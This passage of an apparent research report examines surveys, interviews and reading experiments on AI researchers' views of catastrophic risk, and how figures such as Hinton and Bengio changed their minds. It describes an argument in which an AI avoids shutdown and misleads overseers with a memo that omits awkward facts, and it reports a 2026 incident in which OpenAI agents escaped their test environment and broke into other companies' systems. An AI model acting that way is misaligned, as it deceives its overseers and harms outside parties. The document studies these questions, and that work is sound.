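In reply, AI Impacts points to respondents in its 2023 survey who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. They are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey out of fear of AI. Leaving out the enthusiasts would not change the median.

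This is a good answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but a weaker one to the possibility that researchers who consider the whole topic silly deleted the invitation. The email described the subject as "the future of AI progress", which gave them little reason to delete it. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Still, some recipients do stay away on principle. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Of the 12 who gave them, two mentioned consequences they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down.

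The reply also has a cost. If someone who has hardly thought about the matter writes down 5%, the number is closer to a first reaction than to a settled belief. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, which could mean that reflection makes people more worried or that worried people reflect more. (Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of the more thoughtful group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That cannot be right if, as they report elsewhere, the group's median for the same outcome was 5%.)

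AI Impacts sharply criticizes the UCL survey. It puts the response rate at 4% and says the team does not appear to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias. It also calls the choice of population opaque and says a fifth of the completed surveys seem to be missing.

Some of these criticisms are fair. The UCL team emailed 99,516 people and offered no payment. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. About 5% finished, compared with 14% for AI Impacts, and the 4% figure that AI Impacts cites refers to the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. The other criticisms apply less to the 2026 paper. O'Donovan and colleagues say they drew names at random from authors who had posted papers in four AI-related fields of an online archive, and analysed only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent form. They accept that their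 respondents probably selected themselves to some extent.

The two teams also sampled different people. The archive's authors include social scientists who study AI and engineers who apply it, while AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at the field's most selective venues. This difference, rather than the questions, may explain part of the gap between the surveys.

### Wording and forecasting

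In the AI Impacts survey, people asked about extinction from losing control of advanced AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind gave 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because the second category includes the first. The same thing happened in 2022. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version, but Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Perhaps the narrower wording made it easier to picture a specific story, and so made the outcome seem more plausible.

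Other wordings produce lower estimates. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% with a question that AI Impacts describes as similar but not identical to its own. In a 2023 experiment with college graduates, Karger and colleagues first told people how unlikely some other events are (death by lightning, for example, is 1 in 300,000) and then had them state the risk from AI as "1 in X". This lowered the answers by a factor of nearly a million.

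If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% would shrink to almost nothing. AI Impacts doubts that they would. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is difficult to explain as rounding. These are reasonable points about rounding, but a list of rare events might still have led the same people to a different opinion, and nobody seems to have tried the experiment on AI researchers. For now, the 5% is stronger evidence that researchers consider the danger more than negligible than that they think it is one in twenty.

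There is other evidence that these researchers are poor forecasters. In 2023, their combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, after moving only one year in the previous six. Expectations that change that quickly probably didn't have a firm basis.

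The surveys are a bad guide to how dangerous AI is, but they are better evidence of whether researchers believe it is dangerous, because even a mistaken forecast reveals a belief. Anyone trying to persuade researchers needs to know what they believe. AI Impacts defends the surveys in a similar way, arguing that they disprove the claim people used to make that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

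### The people nobody has surveyed

Neither team looked separately at the staff of frontier AI companies. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Grace and colleagues compared academia with industry and found a median of 5% in both, but "industry" covers anyone at a company who publishes, including people who have never worked on a frontier model. In the UCL survey, people at companies were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The same problem applies to that comparison and to Severin Field's smaller survey.

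Both teams found their respondents through published papers, which is a poor way to reach the people who matter most to this report. Neither team would have invited an engineer who had spent years on a frontier model but published nothing. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers to become harder to reach as companies take over more of the field and keep more of it secret.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees, is the closest thing to a count of worried insiders, but it can't replace a survey. An anonymous survey of everyone at a single frontier company, repeated with the same people a year later, would be much more informative. The companies have their employees' addresses and could run one cheaply, though they might not want to publish the results.

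These surveys measure only opinions. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 to take part, and saying that society should do more safety research did not commit them to doing any. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team reports following up with respondents to see whether those who wanted more safety research, or named extinction as their greatest fear, changed what they worked on.

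## Interviews and reading experiments that tried to change researchers' minds

Few people have tested whether arguments can change AI researchers' beliefs by presenting the arguments and then asking the researchers again what they believe. The largest attempt was a set of 97 interviews in early 2022, and the only randomised one seems to be the reading experiment in Severin Field's survey.

### Ninety-seven conversations

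In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the dangers of advanced AI. Gates invited them by cold email and offered to pay them, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Ninety-two had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and Gates chose the other five on recommendation. The typical interviewee was a man of about 30 at a university, often a doctoral student.

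Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do all the jobs that people do now, and then put two arguments to them:

1. The alignment problem. Suppose a company makes an AI its chief executive and tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics, so a very intelligent system may pursue something its designers did not intend, and that would be dangerous.
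2. Instrumental incentives. The same AI notices that its plans fail whenever somebody shuts it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out the awkward facts. Nobody gave it a wish to survive. It avoids interference because it can achieve almost any goal more easily while it is running.

The interviewees were split. Fifty-five said the first argument was valid, and 55 said the same of the second. These counts are generous because they include anyone who ever called the argument valid. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point. Only 95 answered the question, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid.

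### What researchers objected

The commonest objections to the alignment argument were that:

- engineers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI
- humans have alignment problems too, so misaligned AI could only be so bad
- companies would test their systems and fix faults before release
- nobody would choose an objective that caused such trouble
- alignment doesn't need to be perfect

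Against the second argument, people again said that designers would avoid such objectives, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise. Seventeen worried more about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were worse. Many also assumed that governments or the leading companies were already dealing with the problem or would do so.

In several of these objections, researchers accept that an AI might pursue the wrong goal and deny only that this would do much harm. An engineer who says testing will catch a misaligned system already accepts that a system might be misaligned, so more arguments about how hard it is to specify goals won't persuade her, but evidence about testing might. Little of that evidence was available in 2022, long before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. The comparison with human misalignment is harder to settle with evidence because it depends on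 how much more powerful than any person one expects an AI to become.

Some interviewees never reached these objections because they did not expect such AI to exist. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) concludes that expecting it is roughly a prerequisite for worrying about it. Thirty people said at some point that it would never arrive, though nine of them also gave a rough date, apparently after thinking about it during the conversation. Of the 73 who said it would come, more put it 50 to 200 years away than within 50 years. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT appeared, and far fewer researchers can now believe that such AI is so distant or will never arrive. The same arguments might therefore work better today, though the most persuadable researchers may have since persuaded themselves, leaving a tougher audience.

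A researcher's field also seemed to matter. Among 19 computer-vision researchers, 57% never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30% of the 19 who worked on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning engineers train systems by rewarding them, and many have presumably seen a system collect its reward in a way nobody wanted. Gates warns that the comparisons between fields are too chaotic to trust, which is fair given such small groups.

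### What lasted

Gates asked some interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation. Of the 58 whose answers are on record, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or annoyed, and made the question standard only in later interviews. If none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the share falls to 25%.

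In late July Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, leaving out 11 who had agreed in advance to the release of their transcripts. Eighty-two (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take a new action at work.

The 51% is hard to interpret because Gates asked a yes-or-no question that did not mention the direction of the change, so a researcher who had become more sceptical could truthfully have answered yes. People who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%). Of the 19 respondents who had told Gates at the time that they hadn't changed their minds, seven later reported a lasting effect. For some people, a "lasting effect" may have meant little more than remembering an interesting conversation. "New action" could also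 cover anything from reading a paper to starting a research project.

The interview and follow-up answers are somewhat consistent. People who said in the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and none of the 19 who said they had not changed their minds reported a new action. But none of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research reported a new action either. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and if each had the average 15% chance of acting, all 11 would fail to act about one time in six, so this result may be due to chance.

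A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group, which left interviewees to judge for themselves what effect the interview had. A fair test would have randomly assigned half of them to a conversation about something else, then asked everyone in July what they believed. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from five months of progress in AI, or from politeness towards a friendly interviewer who had paid them. Gates likens the interviews to therapy, thinks the relationship mattered a lot, and says a friendly manner, a knowledge of AI and a Stanford post probably helped. A less likeable or less qualified interviewer might do worse with the same script.

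The analysis had problems too. One assistant sorted most of the answers into categories, without blinding, and Gates did not check all of the sorting. The questions also varied from person to person.

Gates went on to found Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, before closing for lack of money. Arkose reports that 78% of those who returned its feedback form said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of the people it called returned the form, according to its appeal for funds. If the calls did nothing for the others, the share of everyone called would be about 41%. That would still be impressive for a single call, though professionals who agree to talk to a safety organisation are probably already more interested than most.

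### Agreement without action

As a graduate student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with doctoral students. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that the people he spoke to were more open than he had expected. But even those who thought the problem was very big and knew how they could contribute rarely changed what they did.

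He attributes this largely to their careers. A doctoral student needs publications, and safety was not an established academic field. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound like safety work. A researcher who did that could truthfully have told Gates about a "new action" at work, so the 15% may include some people who only relabelled their research.

Hobbhahn also found that people were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with the risk of extinction. They were more interested when he started with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network. He came to think he should explain why some people worry rather than try to convince anyone, because listeners who feel pushed react as they would to a Jehovah's Witness at the door. Academics seem to have reacted the same way to the AI safety field as a whole.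 In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares their old suspicion of alignment to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the most dismissive of the people Hobbhahn met, though he spoke to only a handful. Among Gates's interviewees, by contrast, those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the two arguments (a correlation of 0.37), as were those with more influential publications. The two findings may be compatible, since a young professor at a famous university is both senior to a doctoral student and highly ranked. The interviewers' own status could also explain part of the difference. Hobbhahn suspects that having less experience than the professors counted against him, whereas Gates already had a research post at Stanford.

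Hobbhahn's account is one person's memory of conversations that he did not score or record systematically. Both his pitch and the AI systems he could point to also improved over time. The account is therefore more useful for understanding how people react than for measuring how many he persuaded.

### The readings researchers liked

If the opening matters as much as Hobbhahn thinks, advocates would benefit from knowing which texts to send people. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study in which about 28 researchers, drawn at random from authors at leading conferences, worked through eight introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. Everyone took the material in the same order, over seven sessions totalling about three and a half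 hours.

| Overall rank | Material | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
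| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | 3 |

Gates and Burns conclude that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by and for their peers. In comments, participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns admired the three least popular items, and people already worried about AI tend to recommend them.

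The session order and the visible authorship could both have distorted the ranking. The three least popular items were in sessions 3, 4 and 5. Participants may have disliked their content, but they may also have been tired by then, or Carlsmith's talk on existential risk may have put them off the next two. Giving each person a different order would have settled this. Participants could also see who had written each item, and a claim that sounds deep from a respected colleague can sound speculative from a stranger. The top two, Steinhardt and Gates, averaged 5.7 and 5.4 for liking, and a reader of the study calculated that this difference could easily be due to chance.

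The larger problem is that researchers can enjoy a text without being persuaded by it. Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the material had changed participants' views of the risk. Steinhardt's posts argue that AI systems can acquire surprising new abilities as they grow, which few researchers would dispute, and the part that participants read barely mentions alignment. A researcher could rate it 7 out of 7 and carry on exactly as before. Cotra and Carlsmith, who make the case for catastrophe most directly, ranked near the bottom, so researchers may have liked the safety texts that left out that case.

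That can't be the whole explanation, because Gates's talk came second and is entirely about alignment and existential risk. In it, Gates reports what other machine-learning researchers said about the arguments, including their objections, so the audience may have felt that someone was taking its doubts seriously. Hobbhahn found that detailed arguments in the style of Cotra's usually worked well in conversation. Perhaps an argument that irritates people in writing is easier to accept from someone who can answer questions.

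### A randomised test

Field used the AI model Claude to extract the objections from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, then turned the main ones into nine statements for an experiment. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement before and after reading a short text.

Before the reading, people who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "tool" worldview. In the opposing "agent" worldview, advanced AI spontaneously develops drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. At that stage, 37% agreed with the statement about tools and 51% with the one about drives.

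Field inferred these two camps from correlations, some of them weak, between pairs of answers, and many people probably fall in between. For example, 43% of the sample said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field also found that respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises, in which case teaching people about the research should reduce it.

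There are reasons to doubt this. The sample included about ten AI safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were worried. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Gates's second argument, was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the view that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. And concern may well come first, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so teaching researchers the terms may not worry many of them. When Gates explained the arguments to researchers in person, 40 of the 95 who responded never called the alignment argument valid.

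Field's most quoted figure on this point needs correcting. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

The four texts that Field assigned at random were:

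- "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell's short statement of the alignment problem, which Gates and Burns had also used
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning mainly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario set in the near future
- an article from *WIRED* about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI and served as the baseline

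Respondents rated Russell's text most favourably. Some complaints about the readings echoed the pilot study. One respondent wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Concern rose slightly after the reading, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Field suggests that people's worldviews are robust and may be hard to update.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or 21.75 per group on average. The smallest difference between two groups that an experiment can reliably detect is roughly

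*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*),

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *n* = 21.75, *d* is about 0.85. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, this means a full point on the five-point scale. Academics and professional safety researchers differed by only 1.7 points on the same statement, so a text that takes less than five minutes to read would have had to close about 60% of the gap between them.

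Field could detect a somewhat smaller effect by using each person's earlier answers. If answers before and after the reading had a correlation of 0.8, an analysis of individual changes could detect a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, which is still a large effect for one short article. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups would have found it only about one time in ten. The choice of baseline also made an effect harder to detect, because an article about malicious AI might itself make people more worried.

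So the null result rules out a large change in views from five minutes of reading, which hardly anyone would have expected. A modest effect remains quite possible, and it would be useful because sending an article to thousands of people costs almost nothing. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 392 people per group. With four groups and the same completion rate as Field's survey, an experiment would need nearly 20,000 invitations, slightly more than AI Impacts sent in 2023. Testing one text against one neutral article would need half as many. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI engineers in 2025 or 2026.

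### Persuasive or true

Some people who worry about AI think testing arguments for persuasiveness is itself a mistake. The issue was disputed in 2022 over a contest that offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments, including one-liners, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. In their announcement, *USD20K in prizes AI safety arguments competition*, the organisers asked for "sound arguments that AI risk is real and important". They planned to test the entries on each audience.

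Critics objected that the contest rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true, and paid nothing for arguments that the risk is small. Defenders replied that the organisers had already examined the question and were now trying to communicate the answer, as every political movement does, and that the stakes were too high to be squeamish. One commenter suggested prizes for the best arguments on both sides. Another proposed judging an argument by how well readers could afterwards describe the view of someone worried about the risk, whether or not they shared it. This last idea seems best, because someone who can state an argument accurately is also in a position to find its flaws.

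The pilot study by Gates and Burns led to a similar dispute. Some readers wanted to begin with claims that researchers already accepted and bring up extinction months later, if at all. A critic answered that this technique works equally well for false conclusions, and that people won over by bad arguments would do bad alignment research. The second objection should worry even someone who cares only about results, because researchers have to judge which problems matter, while supporters in a political campaign can help win a vote even if they believe the right thing for the wrong reasons.

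Waiting to mention extinction is much easier to defend than hiding that the argument leads there. Hobbhahn doesn't open with extinction, but he says many of his conversations reached it after half an hour or so, and his listeners could then reject the argument. A researcher who takes up a technical problem without ever hearing about catastrophe doesn't get that chance, and she may choose a version of the problem that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

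*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot built to convince people of the danger from AI, and one of its replies shows how such persuasion can go wrong. A critic asked it why anyone should trust it over the 95% of experts who think doom unlikely. It replied that most of them "haven't studied the core arguments or current evidence about AGI risk". Field's figures suggest that this is partly true, but the same reply could be used to dismiss any expert who disagreed, however well informed. It also omits that many researchers have listened to the core arguments, for up to an hour in Gates's interviews, and still think they are wrong.

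## Researchers who changed their minds, and the events that moved them

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio said they had come to see AI as a serious and perhaps near danger to humanity. LeCun had seen the same systems and heard the same arguments but was not persuaded. All three have publicly explained their reasons.

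### Bengio, who had already read the argument

The fullest account is Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on how people might lose control of superhuman AI, in 2019. He understood the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was good for the world. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected AI to bring society large benefits long before it became dangerous. So he carried on with his research, trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

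When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Few people could have reasoned this way, because it took a specialist to judge how little might still be missing.

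That March he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4. He also read more safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Hinton, a respected colleague, also influenced Bengio. In a talk at Cambridge in May, Hinton argued that AI systems built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because computers calculate exactly and can pass on what they learn far faster than people can (speech carries about 39 bits per second). Bengio found this persuasive, but he had signed the letter two months earlier, so the talk can only have strengthened a concern he already had.

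Changing his mind was painful for Bengio, who told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. He suspects that many researchers avoid this feeling by taking comfort in reassuring arguments, as he once did. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like someone to convince him that there is no need to worry. His testimony deserves some weight because it went against his own interests, at least at first, since he had built his reputation on the work he was now questioning.

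Bengio then changed the focus of his work. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he divides his time between raising awareness of the risks and researching how to curb them. In November 2023 he also became chair of what is now the International AI Safety Report.

### Hinton and the joke

Hinton's change of mind sounds more sudden. He once thought he was contributing to a project that might succeed a century later, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025). He long believed neural networks were inferior to brains. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he used to think AI might need up to 50 years to outsmart people, but by May 2023 had tentatively reduced his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

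Hinton told The Spectator that he was shocked by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. It led him to think that digital intelligence "might just be a much better form" than the biological kind. This jump in capability prompted a new argument, which he later gave at Cambridge and which differs from Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals. Hinton did not claim to be certain, telling the Schwartz Reisman Institute that "nobody really knows what's going to happen" in *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*.

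Hinton left Google that spring, aged 75. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives Hinton's age as one reason and his change of mind as another. PC Gamer reports that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly before resigning, and he had not signed the recent letters calling for a pause. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, so he seems to have left to speak freely rather than in protest.

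His recollections are a reason to treat such accounts with care. At Cambridge in May 2023, he said he had "suddenly changed my mind" a few months earlier, according to the New Statesman. But Google had published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022, more than a year before the talk. Either the change was slower than he remembered or something else completed it. He also told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat, but PC Gamer found a 2016 interview in which he acknowledged that AI might cause problems, though he expected them much later.

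Researchers may honestly misremember why they changed their minds, because people rebuild their memories to fit what they now believe. A scientist may more readily remember being persuaded by evidence than by a friend or the mood of the time. Bengio's account is somewhat more reliable because he wrote it within months of the events and described a gradual change.

### Why LeCun disagreed

In 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected the idea that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. He also doubts that today's systems are very smart. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that language models fool us because they can manipulate language, and that human-level AI needs a different approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture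 at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*.

LeCun thinks the fluency of language models, which alarmed Hinton and Bengio, misleads people. Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT had been similar to LeCun's. That view has become harder to defend now that language models do much of the engineering at the companies that build them. LeCun's other objection, that intelligence alone does not give a machine any wish to dominate, still stands however capable the models become.

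LeCun also distrusts the people giving the warnings. In May 2026, speaking mainly about forecasts of job losses, he said that nobody should listen to AI chief executives, who have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). The Decoder reports that he has accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of intellectual dishonesty for building a technology while warning about it. But LeCun has a stake as well, because his startup is betting that the dominant approach is wrong (The Next Web, *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*). Hinton and Bengio had less to gain from their positions than LeCun or Amodei, though that does not make them right.

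Bengio suggests that researchers also disagree about what caution requires. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio sides with Szilard and later told the interviewer Wiblin that even a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable. He could therefore accept a very low estimate of the risk and still want much stronger precautions than LeCun does.

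### What two famous converts cannot show

Hinton and Bengio attracted attention because they changed their minds. Researchers who tried ChatGPT and thought about Russell's argument without becoming alarmed had no change of mind for newspapers to report. Hinton and Bengio could also speak more freely than most, because Hinton had just left his job at 75 and Bengio was a university professor. A young engineer at OpenAI might be risking a career by speaking out.

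The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to the wider field. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect highly capable machines much sooner, as Hinton and Bengio did. But the researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not visibly rise, despite the release of ChatGPT and the example of Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists.

### The June warning

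In June 2026, Anthropic published evidence of AI's growing role in AI research. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude now wrote most of the company's code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

Anthropic had also given Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance each team closed. Two people closed 23% in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still, Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were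 prepared for.

Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company was asking for a way to slow a race in which it was a front-runner, and Fortune (2026) noted that it was about to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Fortune also described the request as a call for an industry-wide pause. In the text, Anthropic wanted the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* describes more accurately.

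Anthropic's own staff already saw much of this in their daily work, and two of them described it in comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement. Alex Cloud wrote code by hand a year earlier but now gives Claude instructions and lets it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at the company, said models were taking over more of the work every month. Neither mentioned the June report, and for people in their position, watching their own jobs change probably mattered more than reading about it.

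### The July breach

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had broken into other companies' systems was a greater shock. The company called the incident "unprecedented" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused training because of it.

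This reaction baffled the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that Altman had read the literature on AI risk, which made such an event entirely predictable. Alexander now thinks most people will not accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives. He also allows that Altman may only have been pretending to be concerned. If the pause hurt OpenAI as much as Alexander supposes, it is better evidence of real alarm than anything Altman said.

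A less famous convert describes the same gap between knowing and feeling. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by an employee of an AI safety organisation who does not build AI. In 2022 the writer read a well-known list of reasons for doom and found it "intellectually convincing" but not real. By 2026 the writer put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 15%, yet privately thought it ridiculous that an AI might escape during a laboratory test. After the breach, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the likely result unless society responds. The writer had not quite believed the earlier estimate, and the same may be true of many researchers who write 5% in surveys.

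There is less evidence that the breach moved staff at frontier companies. On the day the July statement appeared, 70 of its 1,134 signatories had left public comments, and only one, Walker Smith of Meta, named the breach as a warning. Several others wrote about the speed of AI progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found recent progress a shock. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, kept being surprised however often she updated her predictions, and Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier.

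The comments may understate the breach's influence. The statement was about automated research, so people wrote about that, and OpenAI's staff had reasons not to dwell on their employer's accident. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit, offered Nolan the plausible guess that many signatories felt a general unease that had several causes.

### Experience, ideas and permission

Bengio, Altman and the safety employee had all known the argument for years but became alarmed only when something happened. These events seem to have worked largely by changing how soon people expected advanced AI. Hinton and Bengio shortened their forecasts by decades, and Rahtz, Chan and Kaufmann all wrote about the pace of progress. An engineer who accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous, but expects it after she retires, has little reason to act until she expects it sooner.

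But people drew different lessons from the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, one of the companies breached, said it proved what he had "long believed", that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI. That conclusion also suits his business, as Alexander points out. The economist Tyler Cowen apparently found the limited damage reassuring. Alexander replied that a mild early incident may be followed by much worse ones.

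Earlier arguments may therefore have had more effect than was apparent at the time. The safety employee wrote that "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain power and avoid interference, no longer seemed theoretical. Someone unfamiliar with the idea might have seen an ordinary security failure. Bengio likewise already knew Russell's account of misaligned machines when ChatGPT made him reconsider how soon they might exist. Hinton fits this explanation less well, since he says he had mostly ignored the existential threat and then worked out his own reason to worry.

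A third possibility is that beliefs changed less than people's willingness to express them. Hinton waited until he had left Google to speak out. Alexander argues that the July 2026 statement showed everyone at these companies that senior management approved of wanting a slowdown. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, does not describe changing his mind. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says that he signed simply because he agreed, and that the signatories he knows are sincere. Greater freedom to speak could explain many such signatures, but it cannot explain the accounts of Rahtz, Chan and Kaufmann, who say that events surprised them. Some signatories also did not feel free to speak, since 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously.

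The accounts best fit an explanation in which arguments gave researchers a way to interpret events, the events made their concerns urgent, and colleagues' openness made those concerns safer to express. How much each factor contributed is unknown, because nobody seems to have asked the same engineers privately for their views before and after the summer of 2026.

Concern that rests mainly on one incident is also easy to lose. Almost everyone the breach moved had only read about it, and the story kept changing. Platformer's Casey Newton writes that a later investigation found more agents involved than people had known, and corrected a mistake he had been repeating since July. The new details were mostly more disturbing, but they could have been reassuring. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training,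 which would make the breach weak evidence about whether such training works. He warned worried people against overclaiming. If he is right, an engineer who had taken the breach as proof that alignment methods fail would have to reconsider, while one who had also followed the underlying argument would still have a reason to worry.

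## Open letters on AI risk from 2015 to 2025

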